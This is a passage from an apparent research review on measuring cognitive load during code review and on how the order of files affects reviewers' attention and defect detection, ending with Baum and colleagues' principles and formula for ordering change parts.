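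### Adding a second task

Another method is to give people a very simple second task and see how well they do it. The more attention the main task takes, the more slowly they should respond to the second. Researchers have long used this method to study distraction in drivers.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, applied it to 20 computer science students. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button on their thumb in response. Meanwhile, they read six short Java programs, three of them with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, and answered questions about each program without the chatbot.

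Reactions were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI help, but the NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly. White and colleagues conclude that developers don't accurately perceive how much effort it takes to manage AI tools. The results don't quite establish this, because the study compared 8,048 reaction times but only 120 ratings, so a real difference in the ratings would have been much easier to miss. The analysis also probably makes the 11.2% look more certain than it is, because it allowed for some students reacting more slowly than others in general, but not for AI help slowing some students more than others.

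It is also unclear why the students reacted more slowly with AI help. They had a second screen to watch, questions to think up and explanations to compare with the code. The researchers left out the periods when students were typing, and reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions afterwards, so operating the chatbot can't be the whole explanation. Without AI help, students reacted fastest while working on the medium-sized programs of about 45 lines, rather than the small ones of about 30, so longer programs did not always produce slower reactions.

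A vibration suits code review better than a flashing light because it leaves the eyes free for reading. But the second task itself takes some attention, so it slightly changes the load it is meant to measure.

### Watching the eyes

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks. The gaze pauses on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jumps to the next, and each pause is called a fixation. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites earlier research that links longer fixations to greater strain on working memory. *An Eye for Trust* (2026), a study in which developers reviewed patches, measures cognitive load by the number of fixations and their average and total duration.

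*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with total duration. In its experiment, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels marked some passages as AI-generated and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for some participants but not for others.

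Participants looked at the passages for longer when they had a label. For one 25-line passage, the time rose from about 25 seconds to 40. The jumps between fixations stayed the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that people read equally thoroughly with and without the label. The code was identical, so its difficulty can't explain the extra time. Participants may have been suspicious of AI or may have been comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used. Either could have raised their cognitive load, but the extra time alone doesn't show that it did.

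Blinking is even harder to interpret. According to *Using Biometrics*, people blink more under load in physical or listening tasks, but less when reading something demanding on a screen. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. A reviewer's pupils will shrink when they switch from a dark code editor to a white web page, however hard they are thinking.

### Heart and skin signals

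The autonomic nervous system, which controls the pupils, also regulates the heart and the sweat glands. As Cruz (2022) explains in *iReview*, a master's thesis from the University of Coimbra, one part of this system prepares the body for action and another calms it down. The time between heartbeats varies slightly, in a pattern that depends on the balance between the two parts. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Some smartwatches and wristbands can record both heartbeat timing and skin conductance.

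Hijazi and colleagues, also at Coimbra, used heart signals to judge how well people had reviewed code. In their 2021 experiment, which Cruz describes, participants wore heart sensors while reviewing programs containing planted bugs. An eye tracker recorded which region of the code they were looking at, and a machine-learning model classified each region as well or badly reviewed. Madeira (2022), in a talk also called *iReview*, explains that a region counted as well reviewed only if the reviewer had found all its bugs.

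In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023) report that their method predicted review quality with 87.77% accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.85.

These figures are the accuracy of the whole prediction, not of the load measurement alone. According to Madeira, the model also used the reviewer's experience, the complexity of the code, the time spent on each region and the number of times the reviewer returned to it. Even without a sensor, anyone could guess that a beginner who spent ten seconds on a complicated function had probably missed something. Measuring how much the body signals contribute would require comparing the model's accuracy with and without them.

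Heart signals are also slow. *Optimal frequency bands for pupillography for maximal correlation with HRV* (Medeiros, Bernardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for the slower variations in heart rate as 0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second, so one cycle takes between about 7 and 25 seconds. A reviewer can look from a call to its definition and back in much less time. A smartwatch might therefore show that a whole review was demanding, but not that a particular comparison was.

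### Recording the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. Researchers usually separate the signal into slower and faster waves and look for the combination that best distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, a study of 26 programmers, the load estimated from EEG agreed with NASA-TLX ratings. Complexity metrics are calculated from the code itself, for example by counting its branches. For some programs, they differed considerably from both the EEG estimates and the ratings, so a program with many branches is not necessarily harder to understand.

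Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which regions of the brain are active by detecting the extra oxygen-rich blood they receive. This effect peaks about five seconds after the activity begins. A scan also picks up other brain activity, such as seeing the screen, so researchers compare scans of people doing two tasks that are as similar as possible except for the process being studied.

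Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, were the first to use fMRI to scan the brains of people reading code. In the main task, 17 participants worked out what short Java programs would print, including one that reversed the word "Hello". In the comparison task, they looked for mistakes they could find without understanding the program, such as a missing bracket or quotation mark.

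Five brain regions were more active when people had to understand the code. Other research has linked these regions to working memory, attention and language, so Siegmund and colleagues conclude that understanding code involves all three. This inference is uncertain because one region can take part in many processes. For working memory, though, the conclusion is plausible even without a scan, since working out what a loop will print requires remembering values that keep changing. The experiment shows that the task uses working memory, but not how close anyone came to their limit.

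Three years later, Floyd, Santander and Weimer included code review in *Decoding the representation of code in the brain*. They scanned the brains of 29 students who judged statements about code, accepted or rejected real pull requests from GitHub, and accepted or rejected edits to English prose. A program could distinguish understanding code from reviewing prose from brain activity alone with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The more skilled a student was, the more similar their brain activity was for code and prose (r = −0.44 between skill and how distinct the patterns were). This similarity does not in itself show a lower load, although experts may well find code easier to read.

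In *EEG as a potential ground truth for the assessment of cognitive state*, Medeiros, Simões and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods by having 21 programmers look for bugs in short C programs while lying in a scanner with electrodes on their heads. Some features of the EEG signal rose and fell with activity in the insula, a region that earlier scans had linked to looking for bugs. The features that tracked this activity best varied from person to person, so a formula that estimates load well for one programmer may work poorly for another.

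### Do the measures agree?

The strongest agreement is between EEG and ratings. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* reports a correlation of 0.829 between them, but this figure combines people's results for three programs, one easy and two hard. If both measures always gave the easy program a lower score than the hard ones but were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.67. Much of the agreement may therefore come from everybody finding the same program easy, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two people is closer to overload.

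Pupil and heart signals agree much less. Medeiros and colleagues compared them in their 2025 paper, using recordings from the bug-finding experiment in the scanner. Even with the pupil analysis that best matched the heart signal, the average correlation was only 0.24, which means one signal accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The result was nearly the same when they added data from people doing mental arithmetic.

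When two measures agree only weakly, either may be wrong, or both may be accurate but respond to different things. For example, a reviewer's pupils may widen for a second at a confusing line, while their heart rate reflects several minutes of growing frustration. If the measures do respond to different things, researchers can't use them interchangeably, and a study that finds an effect on "cognitive load" with one may find none with another.

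### Memory, effort or stress?

A researcher studying delocalized defects needs to know whether remembering distant facts causes the load, and none of these measures can establish that by itself. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) warns that body signals also reflect movement, emotions, surroundings and individual differences. Cruz expects a reviewer who struggles with code to feel stressed, and uses the same heart measure as a sign of both stress and difficulty. A reviewer who understands the code but has a deadline in ten minutes might produce a similar reading.

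Brain scans only partly solve the problem. Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues studied the multiple demand system, a group of brain regions that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks. Activity there can show that reading a program is hard work, but not whether the effort comes from remembering values, following complicated logic or simply concentrating.

Effort causes the most trouble in practice, because the same load measurement can be a good or bad sign depending on how hard the reviewer tried. In describing the Coimbra project, Madeira treats high load as a sign that the reviewer had difficulty understanding the code, while Cruz looks for regions where the reviewer was not engaged enough. Low load could mean that a region was easy or that the reviewer gave up on it, and high load could mean confusion or careful work. The researchers can partly separate these cases by checking whether the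 reviewer found the planted bugs, but a team at work has no planted bugs to check against.

Choosing a good comparison can improve a measurement of cognitive load more than using a better sensor. Siegmund and colleagues could attribute the difference between their scans to understanding because both tasks used nearly the same code. To isolate memory load, researchers could give participants the same code and question, and vary only whether participants can see the necessary definition or have to remember it. Stress and general difficulty would then be much the same in both conditions.

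### From short programs to whole changes

The code in these studies is short, partly for technical reasons. In Siegmund and colleagues' scanner, participants used a mirror to see a small screen that fit about 20 lines. They couldn't scroll because moving would have blurred the scan.

| Study | Participants | Task | Code shown at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegmund and colleagues | 17 | Work out what a program prints | About 20 lines at most |
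| Floyd and colleagues | 29 students | Accept or reject a pull request | At most 10 changed lines in one or two files |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 21 programmers | Find bugs | 9 to 42 lines |
| White and colleagues | 20 students | Understand a program | About 30 to 70 lines |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Review a new file | About 77 lines |

By comparison, large change A in the jEdit experiment had 490 lines in seven files. Reviewing it involves work that hardly occurs in a 40-line program, such as deciding which file to open next, remembering where a method was and noticing that two distant parts belong together. Siegmund and colleagues also replaced meaningful variable names so that participants had to work through the code line by line. Khojah and colleagues removed calls to other files so that only the label would influence where people looked. These changes make the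 results easier to interpret, but they remove the familiar names that let experts form chunks and the connections between files that make defects delocalized.

These studies may still apply when a reviewer is reading a single method, but they can't show whether or how load builds up over half an hour and many files. Dividing code into parts doesn't always make it harder to read. The BASE initiative's *BASE Mental Effort Monitoring Dataset*, also from Coimbra, includes two programs of 42 and 49 lines, and its description suggests that the first may be easier to read because it has two functions instead of one.

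No study appears to have measured load specifically while reviewers were looking for a delocalized defect. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues came closest, since the three jEdit changes contain six such defects. But each participant gave one set of ratings for a whole review, which also covered the local defects and all the correct code. On average, participants found only 2% to 13% of the defects in each change, so there were few successful searches to compare with unsuccessful ones.

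The method of Hijazi and colleagues would have a different problem, because it judges each region of code separately. A reviewer can read both the definition of `columnMoved` and the call to it carefully and still not notice that the arguments are swapped. Both regions might look well reviewed even though the reviewer failed to connect them.

EEG and a second task are fast enough to measure load during the few seconds when a reviewer compares a call with its definition, but each comparison yields very little data. With a vibration every three to five seconds, six delocalized defects might give a dozen useful reaction times per reviewer. White and colleagues had about 400 per student and found a difference of 11%.

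## In what order do reviewers read a change, and what happens to the files that come last?

How much a reviewer has to remember at a given moment depends partly on what they have already read. Most review tools list the files alphabetically, but reviewers can open them in any order. In a 2017 study, Baum and colleagues recorded how reviewers moved through the files at a medium-sized software company with about 20 developers.

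### Following the list

The recordings cover 292 reviews from the autumn of 2016. In 156 of them (53%), the reviewer began with the first file in the list. Of 8,254 moves between files, 3,071 (37%) went to the next file in the list. The median review had 11.5 files, so a reviewer choosing at random would have picked the next file roughly one time in ten. Some of the moves to the next file may also have followed a connection in the code, because alphabetical order keeps files from the same folder together.

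Reviewers averaged about 28 moves per review, so many of them probably returned to files they had already seen. In 55% of reviews, they also opened files that were not part of the change. Their review tool was built into their code editor, so they could easily jump from a function call to its definition.

Reviewers who work in a web browser seem to follow the list of files more closely. Baum and colleagues also surveyed reviewers, and of the 132 who answered questions about their reading order, 73% said they often or always start with the file shown first and 66% often or always continue with the next one. Among users of web-based tools, 23 of 106 said they always continue in the tool's order, compared with 1 of 24 whose tool was built into their programming environment. Experienced reviewers were also less likely to always continue in that order.

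In a much larger survey, Rahman and colleagues asked developers from 182 open-source projects how they work through a change with several files. Alphabetical order was the most common answer, at 42.4%. Among GitHub users, 30% said they begin with the files they consider most important, and 15% said they read related files together. These answers are weaker evidence than recordings because people may describe their habits as more deliberate than they are.

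### Working out the order from comments

Few companies record which files a reviewer opens, but GitHub stores the time of every comment. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) used these times to reconstruct the order in which reviewers went through the files in 23,241 reviews from 100 Java and Python projects. They included only one reviewer's comments from the first round of each review, since later comments may respond to earlier ones.

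Suppose a tool lists files A, B and C, and a reviewer comments on A, then C, then B. Going from C to B is a step back, because B is higher in the list. Bouraffa and colleagues classed a review as non-alphabetical if it contained at least one step back, and 44.6% of the reviews did.

This percentage depends heavily on how many files receive comments. If a reviewer commented once on each of two files in random order, they would step back half the time. With three files, only one of the six orders is alphabetical, so the figure would be 83%. A high percentage among reviews with many commented files is therefore not evidence that reviewers ignored the list.

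Larger reviews stayed closer to the tool's alphabetical order. Among reviews with three commented files that departed from this order, 77% began with a file other than the first, close to the 80% expected by chance. Among those with ten commented files, 49% did, compared with about 90% expected by chance. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers of larger changes fall back on the tool's order. These reviewers appear to work mostly down the list and occasionally jump back.

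The researchers also looked for other orders among the non-alphabetical reviews. In 20.6%, the comments went from the file with the largest edit to the one with the smallest. In 17.6%, they began with the file most similar to the pull request's title and description. When reviewers commented on both tests and production code (the code that users run), 29% dealt with all the tests first. Some of these matches are coincidences, because when a reviewer comments on only two files, the larger edit comes first half of the time by chance. In reviews with many commented files, the matches almost disappeared.

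Reviewers commented on an average of 42.1% of the files in non-alphabetical reviews and 39.0% in alphabetical ones. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest this may be a reason to encourage reviewers to depart from the default order. But each additional file a reviewer comments on is another chance to go back to a file earlier in the alphabetical order, so commenting on more files could by itself make a review look non-alphabetical.

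Comment times also don't record silent reading. A reviewer may read all the files from top to bottom, decide what matters and then comment in a different order. On average, about 60% of the files in these changes received no comment from the reviewer, so the data can't show when, or whether, the reviewer read them. This is a particular problem for studying delocalized defects, because if a reviewer goes from a call to its definition, finds that they match and returns without commenting, the data don't record the comparison.

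### Fewer comments further down

If reviewers start at the top and sometimes read later files less carefully, those files should receive fewer comments. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues examined this in *First Come First Served*, using 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Only 26,685 of these pull requests had any review comments from people. Files further down tended to receive fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.203. The correlation was weaker, at −0.152, when the researchers considered only the first version of each change and its comments.

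They then built a statistical model that also included the number of lines added and deleted, whether the file contained tests, and how many people commented. Position still made a difference. The model's coefficients imply that the last of five files has roughly 24% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first, if the files are otherwise alike. A file's contents can matter more than its position, since being a test file lowers the odds by about half.

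Reviewers might also comment on a problem once and ask the author to fix it in all the later files, which would reduce the number of comments on those files even if reviewers read them just as attentively. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests for such comments and found them in only eight.

Derek Jones reanalysed the data in *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (Shape of Code blog, 2022). He estimated that each file receives 16% fewer comments than the one before it, so the fifth would receive half as many as the first (0.84⁴ = 0.50). However, his best model explained only 36% of the variation in comments, even though it also included the size of the edit, whether the file was a test and the number of commenters. Each additional commenter multiplied the number of comments by 2.4, a much larger effect than moving a file up one place.

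Later files also tended to receive fewer comments in a commercial product. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) studied reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming environment made by JetBrains, where most of the researchers worked. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.121, weaker than on GitHub.

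### The same defect in the first or last file

Fregnan and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which they moved the same defects between the top and bottom of the list. They analysed the results of 106 participants, who reviewed a change with five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. One file calculated a customer's discount. Its documentation promised 10% to membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2:

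```
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5)
    discountRate = 0.1;
```

Another file calculated shipping costs by country. The `break` command was missing after the line for the United Kingdom, so the program continued to the next line and doubled the cost. For 56 participants, the discount file came first and the shipping file last, and for the other 50, the two were swapped. The researchers renamed the files so that both versions were in alphabetical order.

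| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was significant for the wrong discount (p = 0.011) but not for the missing `break` (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the missing `break` takes less effort to find, because a reviewer can recognise the pattern without understanding what the code is for. To notice the wrong discount, the reviewer has to compare the condition with the documentation. This explanation is plausible, but reviewers also found the missing `break` somewhat more often when it was in the first file, and the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed.

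The evidence that position matters is clearer when the defects are pooled. Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of those who found only one, 34 found the defect in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.5% of such experiments.

The paper's best-known result is that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the wrong discount when it was in the last file rather than the first. Odds are the number of people who found a defect divided by the number who missed it, which gives 34/22 = 1.55 for the first file and 18/32 = 0.56 for the last. The percentage of people who found the defect fell less steeply, by about two fifths, from 61% to 36%. Rahman and colleagues' survey reports the result as "64% less likely" and applies it to defects in general, although it concerns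 only one of the study's two defects.

Jones accepted that position had an effect, about as large as that of three years of Java experience. But his model explained almost none of the variation in who found which defect, and he called the effects tiny compared with whatever else was involved. Even for the wrong discount, position accounts for only about 6% of the variation. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a new file order. Still, a rise from 40% to 57% in defects found would matter to a team with hundreds of reviews, even though position is a poor predictor of whether a particular reviewer will find a particular defect.

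Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Part of this difference may be time spent getting their bearings, since a review normally opens at the top. When the researchers later revealed the defects and asked whether position had affected the result, more than 70% of participants said no for each defect, so reviewers can't be expected to correct for the effect themselves.

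Both defects were local, and the researchers kept connections between distant files to a minimum. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers check later files less successfully, but not that they have forgotten the earlier ones.

### Sorting by the size of the edit

If early files get more attention, a tool could put the files that need it most at the top. Bagirov and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by sorting files by the number of lines added and removed, largest first. They used 9,475 past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA and assumed that a file needed attention if it had received a comment. A typical change had about 15 files, of which fewer than two had comments.

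One of their measures scores a review 1 if the top file has a comment, 1/2 if the highest file with a comment is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The average score was 0.49 for random order, 0.54 for alphabetical order and 0.56 for sorting by size. Sorting by size improved on alphabetical order by a statistically significant but very small amount. The improvement was larger for Kotlin files (from 0.45 to 0.54) and not significant for Java. Sorting by size did no better than alphabetical order at placing commented files among the top ten.

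The reviewers in this study saw the files in alphabetical order, never sorted by size. They probably commented more on the files that came first, which favours alphabetical order in the comparison. But larger edits have more lines to comment on, which favours sorting by size. In 235 reviews, Bagirov and colleagues identified files that reviewers commented on only in a later round. Sorting by size made no significant difference for these files, which a better order should help most.

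### What reviewers say about alphabetical order

Rahman and colleagues found that only 10.2% of those who answered considered alphabetical order optimal, while 53.9% did not and the rest were neutral. People who followed it were no happier with it than people who didn't. Its defenders mostly valued being able to predict where a file would be, or said that order hardly matters in a small change.

Two figures in the survey's abstract should be read with caution. The abstract gives 57.6% as the share of developers who reported more switching between contexts, disrupted reasoning and fatigue, but in the results 57.6% is the share who read in some other order. The abstract also gives 63.9% as the share who were concerned that the default order may cause them to miss bugs. That figure combines "yes" and "maybe" answers to a question about whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect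 problems, and only about 8% answered "yes".

In written answers about reviewing several files in general, 37.7% of reviewers said it was hard to understand a change's overall impact, and 28.5% mentioned the difficulty of keeping track of dependencies between files. Some had to reread files because they had lost the context. Others wrote a comment, then found that a later file made it irrelevant.

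The survey also asked what happens when files are not in the reviewer's preferred order. The most common complaint, in 695 of 2,231 answers, was time lost to scrolling and searching. Another 499 concerned mental strain, 473 difficulty seeing how the edits fit together, 369 the risk of a careless review, and 169 frustration or loss of motivation. Only 26 expressed indifference, but the question invited people to name a difficulty.

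About 41% of reviewers said they rearrange the files in their heads or use another tool to help. One described remembering the next three to six items in their own order. By Miller's and Cowan's estimates, that alone could take up most of a person's working memory and leave little for the code.

When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what order they would prefer, the answers included following the dependencies between files (489 answers), grouping files by module or purpose (452), putting the most critical edits first (405) and sorting by size (only 20). There were also 427 requests for links between related files, which would make the order less important. About 63% of reviewers supported being able to customise the order. The survey did not test whether any of these orders would help reviewers find defects.

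### Why do later files get less attention?

Reviewers might check later files less well because they tire, because they assume that important files come first, or because later files differ from earlier ones. The remedy depends on the cause. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it would not help if the last files are tests that the reviewer considers unimportant.

Fregnan and colleagues favour declining attention as the explanation. Psychologists have observed that attention declines as people go through a sequence of items, and one reviewer in the survey described being tired "by the time I reach the bottom". But the change in the experiment had only about 250 lines, and participants in the jEdit experiment did not get worse at finding swapped arguments after another half hour of reviewing. Reviewers may lose interest or want to finish before they are exhausted. Fregnan and colleagues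 also suggest that reviewers may use up their working memory on the first files. This is less convincing for their own experiment, where the files had few connections, so reviewers had little to remember from one to the next.

Nobody has directly tested whether reviewers assume that important files come first. Many must know the list is alphabetical, and some in the survey complained that the main file is often halfway down, but they could still treat the top of the list as the place for careful work. To separate this habit from tiredness, researchers could ask some participants to read from the bottom up. Tiredness would then make these participants miss more defects in the files at the top, which they read last, while a belief that the top matters most would still make them miss more at the bottom.

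Differences between files contribute to the pattern on GitHub. In the 2022 talk *Code review effectiveness*, Bacchelli reports that reviewers are only about half as likely to discuss test files as production files when a change contains both. Tests also tend to come late in alphabetical order, and their position matters. In an experiment that Bacchelli describes, reviewers who saw the test file first were much more likely to find the defect in it, and no less likely to find those in the production code. The experiment with the discount and shipping files also shows that differences between files can't be the whole explanation, because the same code was at the top for one group and at the bottom for the other.

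It is harder to tell whether neglect of later files lets more defects through in real projects. Rahman and colleagues checked pull requests for later bug fixes. By their measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation between position and hidden bugs was only 0.022. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes the effect of position with that of the change's size. Files early in the alphabet may more often contain defect-prone shared code, which would hide part of any harm from being last.

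A delocalized defect is spread across more than one part of the code, so it has no single position in the reading order. In the jEdit column change, a reviewer could miss the swapped arguments by skimming either the call or the definition, so putting only one of them at the top would not be enough to prevent a miss. The distance between the two files in the list may also matter, but none of these studies varied it.

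## What would be the best order in which to read a change?

A reviewer who reads the call to `columnMoved` straight after its definition has little to remember. If ten other parts come in between, the reviewer has to remember the order of the two inputs or go back and look. Baum and colleagues therefore asked in their 2017 study how a review tool should arrange the parts of a change. They call an order for reading all the parts a tour. They used interviews, a survey and earlier research on reading to derive six principles for a good tour and a formula for comparing two tours.

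### Sorting interviews and a survey

The researchers interviewed 12 developers with 2 to 23 years of experience. They took real code changes of 7 to 10 parts, mostly in Java, and printed each part on its own sheet of paper. They labelled the sheets with random words, since numbers could have suggested an order, and shuffled them. Each developer arranged the sheets in the order they considered best for a review, thinking aloud, and then explained their choice. The interviewer then showed them a different order and asked why theirs was better. Ten developers sorted a change to an unfamiliar program, and the other two sorted changes to a program they knew. The developers chose different orders and generally accepted that others could work too, but they gave many of the same reasons.

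The researchers then tested their first ideas in an online survey. They invited 3,020 developers, and 201 of those who responded had experience with change-based review. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

The survey described changes in the abstract. In one situation, respondents imagined three changed methods named after colours. Green provides data that blue uses, while purple is in the same package as green but has no other connection to either. Respondents ranked the three methods and then chose between pairs of orders. Someone who prefers "green, blue, purple" to "green, purple, blue" wants to keep the related methods together.

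These answers are opinions, and nobody in the interviews or the survey had to find a defect. Baum and colleagues assumed that the orders developers consider good are mostly the ones that work, and wanted later experiments to make this assumption unnecessary. Survey respondents were also told which methods were related, which a reviewer usually has to discover from the code.

### The six principles

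1. Put related change parts as close together as possible.
2. Give the reviewer information before they need it.
3. When these two aims conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat a group of closely related parts as a single chunk when arranging the rest.
5. Two parts are closest when both are on the screen at the same time.
6. Follow rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

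Grouping related parts has the strongest support. Of 123 respondents, 102 preferred the order that kept related parts together, 14 preferred the other and 7 had no preference. In another situation, where respondents arranged the parts themselves, 102 of 108 put the related ones together. Interviewees said this saves them from going back to something they have already left, and that inconsistencies and duplicated code are easier to notice in neighbouring parts.

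In the survey's question about a method that four other methods call, 111 of 130 respondents rated the order that starts with the called method among the best. This suggests that information should come before the reviewer needs it, although the survey had no question designed to test that. A reviewer who already knows what a method does can judge each call immediately. Otherwise they have to make an assumption, as Letovsky and Soloway's programmers did, and may never check it.

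The survey tested which aim matters more by asking respondents to choose between them. The order "green, purple, blue" gives the information first but separates the related methods. "Blue, green, purple" keeps them together but in the wrong direction. A random half of respondents answered a similar question about the declaration of an attribute (a piece of data that belongs to a class) and its use. In total, 82 preferred closeness, 26 preferred the right direction and 11 had no preference, so 76% of those with a preference chose closeness. This makes sense if the danger lies in unchecked assumptions, because a reviewer can soon check an assumption when the answer is in the next part.

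No interviewee stated the principle about chunks. Baum and colleagues added it because it explained some of the orders people had produced and agreed with research on how the mind groups information. In two survey questions, 35 and 38 of 50 respondents preferred the tour that followed it. The principle about the screen rests only on remarks, such as one respondent's wish to see all five related changes at once. This principle concerns the tool's layout more than the reading order.

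For the last principle, the survey included an order based on no sensible rule, and 112 of 130 respondents rated it among the worst. One interviewee said that visible groups with sensible names would have made an order easier to understand. Developers already follow this principle when they keep each commit (a set of edits saved together under a short description) to one topic, which makes the commit a labelled group of related parts.

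Baum suggests in *BBS Ordering Principles* that the list probably applies to many other things people read. Most of it would be familiar to anyone who has edited a textbook. The claim that grouping should take priority over direction is less obvious, and it matters whenever a tool can't satisfy both.

### What research on texts adds

Baum and colleagues compared their principles with research on ordinary texts. They cite a 1977 experiment by Walter Kintsch and colleagues in which people took longer to read stories with scrambled paragraphs, and remembered them less well when time was limited. Other studies they cite found that readers understand news better when explanations are next to the events they explain, and that people remember stories as a hierarchy of episodes, which resembles the groups within groups that the chunk principle produces.

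Kintsch's model of reading could explain why distance matters. It assumes that people read in small portions and keep only the one or two most strongly connected ideas in working memory from one portion to the next (Salmerón, Kintsch and Cañas, 2006, *Reading strategies and prior knowledge in learning from hypertext*). The further apart two related passages are, the more likely it is that the reader no longer has the earlier one in mind when they reach the later one. If code review works the same way, a reviewer may fail to connect a call with its definition even after understanding both.

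A code change resembles a hypertext, a text whose sections link to one another so readers can choose their own path. Hypertext researchers proposed guided tours in the 1980s, and some later generated them automatically from patterns in the links. Baum and colleagues took a similar approach.

### Which parts are related?

Interviewees mentioned eight kinds of relation between parts of a change. One part can use data from another, call it, inherit from it or use something it declares. Two parts can also be in the same file, look similar, depend on each other logically or belong together in the course of development.

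Most of these relations have a direction, such as from a declaration to its use, and some, like a call, are either present or absent. Similarity has no direction and is a matter of degree. The survey answers suggest that some relations are stronger than others. Among respondents with a preference, 94% wanted to keep methods together when one provided data for the other, while 78% wanted to keep an attribute's declaration together with its use. A larger share also preferred closeness over direction for data (83%) than for declarations (64%).

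### From principles to a formula

The formula starts from a graph in which each change part is a point and each relation is an arrow. Each arrow's label gives the type of relation and a name, for example "calls `m`". A relation without a direction becomes two arrows, one in each direction.

A star in the graph is one part, the core, together with all the parts that have the same relation to it, such as a method and all its callers. A star pattern describes which stars to look for and how to rate the order of their parts. In the pattern for reading a called method before its callers, an order has a rating of 1 if it begins with the core and 0 otherwise.

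A tour contains a match if all the parts of a star are next to one another, with nothing else in between. After finding a match, we merge its parts into one, both in the tour and in the graph. The merged part keeps the arrows that connected its members to the rest of the change. We then look for further matches in the shorter tour. If a tour contains several matches, we do this separately for each. All the matches found along the way make up the tour's match set, M(t):

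```
M(t) = the matches in t, plus, for each match m in t,
       everything in M(t with the parts of m merged)
```

The relation ≥T, which Baum and colleagues read as "is better than", compares two tours by their match sets:

```
t1 ≥T t2   if   M(t1) ⊃ M(t2)
           or   M(t1) = M(t2), and every match has at least
                as high a rating in t1 as in t2
```

The first line means that t1 has all the matches of t2 and at least one more. The formula uses ratings only when the match sets are equal, so grouping takes priority over direction. Merging handles chunks.

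Baum and colleagues predict that if t1 ≥T t2 and everything else is equal, reviewers will be at least as efficient and effective with t1 as with t2. They also predict that efficiency will be strictly higher for some pairs of tours, but the formula doesn't specify which pairs or how large the gain will be.

### A change with three parts

Suppose a change has the parts a, b and c, and the only relation is that a and b are similar. In four of the six possible tours, (a, b, c), (b, a, c), (c, a, b) and (c, b, a), the similar parts are neighbours, so the match set contains {a, b}. Merging a and b leaves two parts with no relation, so there are no further matches. In (a, c, b) and (b, c, a), part c comes between the similar parts, so the match set is empty. Any of the first four tours is therefore better than (a, c, b).

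The comparison between (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) is less clear. Both have the same match, with a before b, so their ratings are the same. By the formula printed in 2017, each is at least as good as the other, so they tie. But in their 2019 paper, Baum and colleagues use this example and call the two tours incomparable, meaning that the theory doesn't specify which is better.

The difference affects what an experiment could refute. The theory predicts that reviewers will do equally well with both tours if they tie, but makes no prediction if they are incomparable. The 2019 reading is safer, because the position of an unrelated part can matter, as it did for the wrong discount in *First Come First Served*. A defect of that kind in part c could easily make (c, a, b) the better tour. The tie also conflicts with the description of ≥T as a partial order, in which two different tours can't each be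 at least as good as the other.

### A change with five parts

A more complex example is a change with five parts: a method m, its three callers x, y and z, and an unrelated correction to a message, u. The only star consists of m and its callers, and its parts are neighbours only if u comes first or last, which happens in 48 of the 120 possible tours. The best tours are the 12 of these in which m comes before its callers. The other 36 rank second, and the remaining 72 have no matches.

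Those 72 include (m, x, y, u, z), where only one caller is out of place. The formula scores this tour no higher than (x, u, y, m, z). Respondents' opinions partly support this strictness. Of 113 respondents, 85 considered an order not very useful or not at all useful if one unrelated part came between related ones, and 82 said the same about two unrelated parts. But a method can have twenty callers, and one stray caller seems unlikely to be as bad as scattering all twenty.

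Now replace u with t, a test that calls x. There are two stars, m with its callers and x with its test, and merging either star produces another match if the remaining parts are neighbours:

| Tour | m, x, y, z together | x, t together | Merged m, x, y, z next to t | m, y, z together with merged x, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (m, y, z, x, t) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (t, x, y, z, m) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
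| (m, x, y, z, t) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| (m, y, x, t, z) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (m, t, y, x, z) | No | No | No | No |

The tour (m, y, z, x, t) has all four matches, each rated 1 because the called part always comes first. The tour (m, z, y, x, t) is equally good, and these two are better than the other 118. In both, x comes last among the callers so that its test can follow directly.

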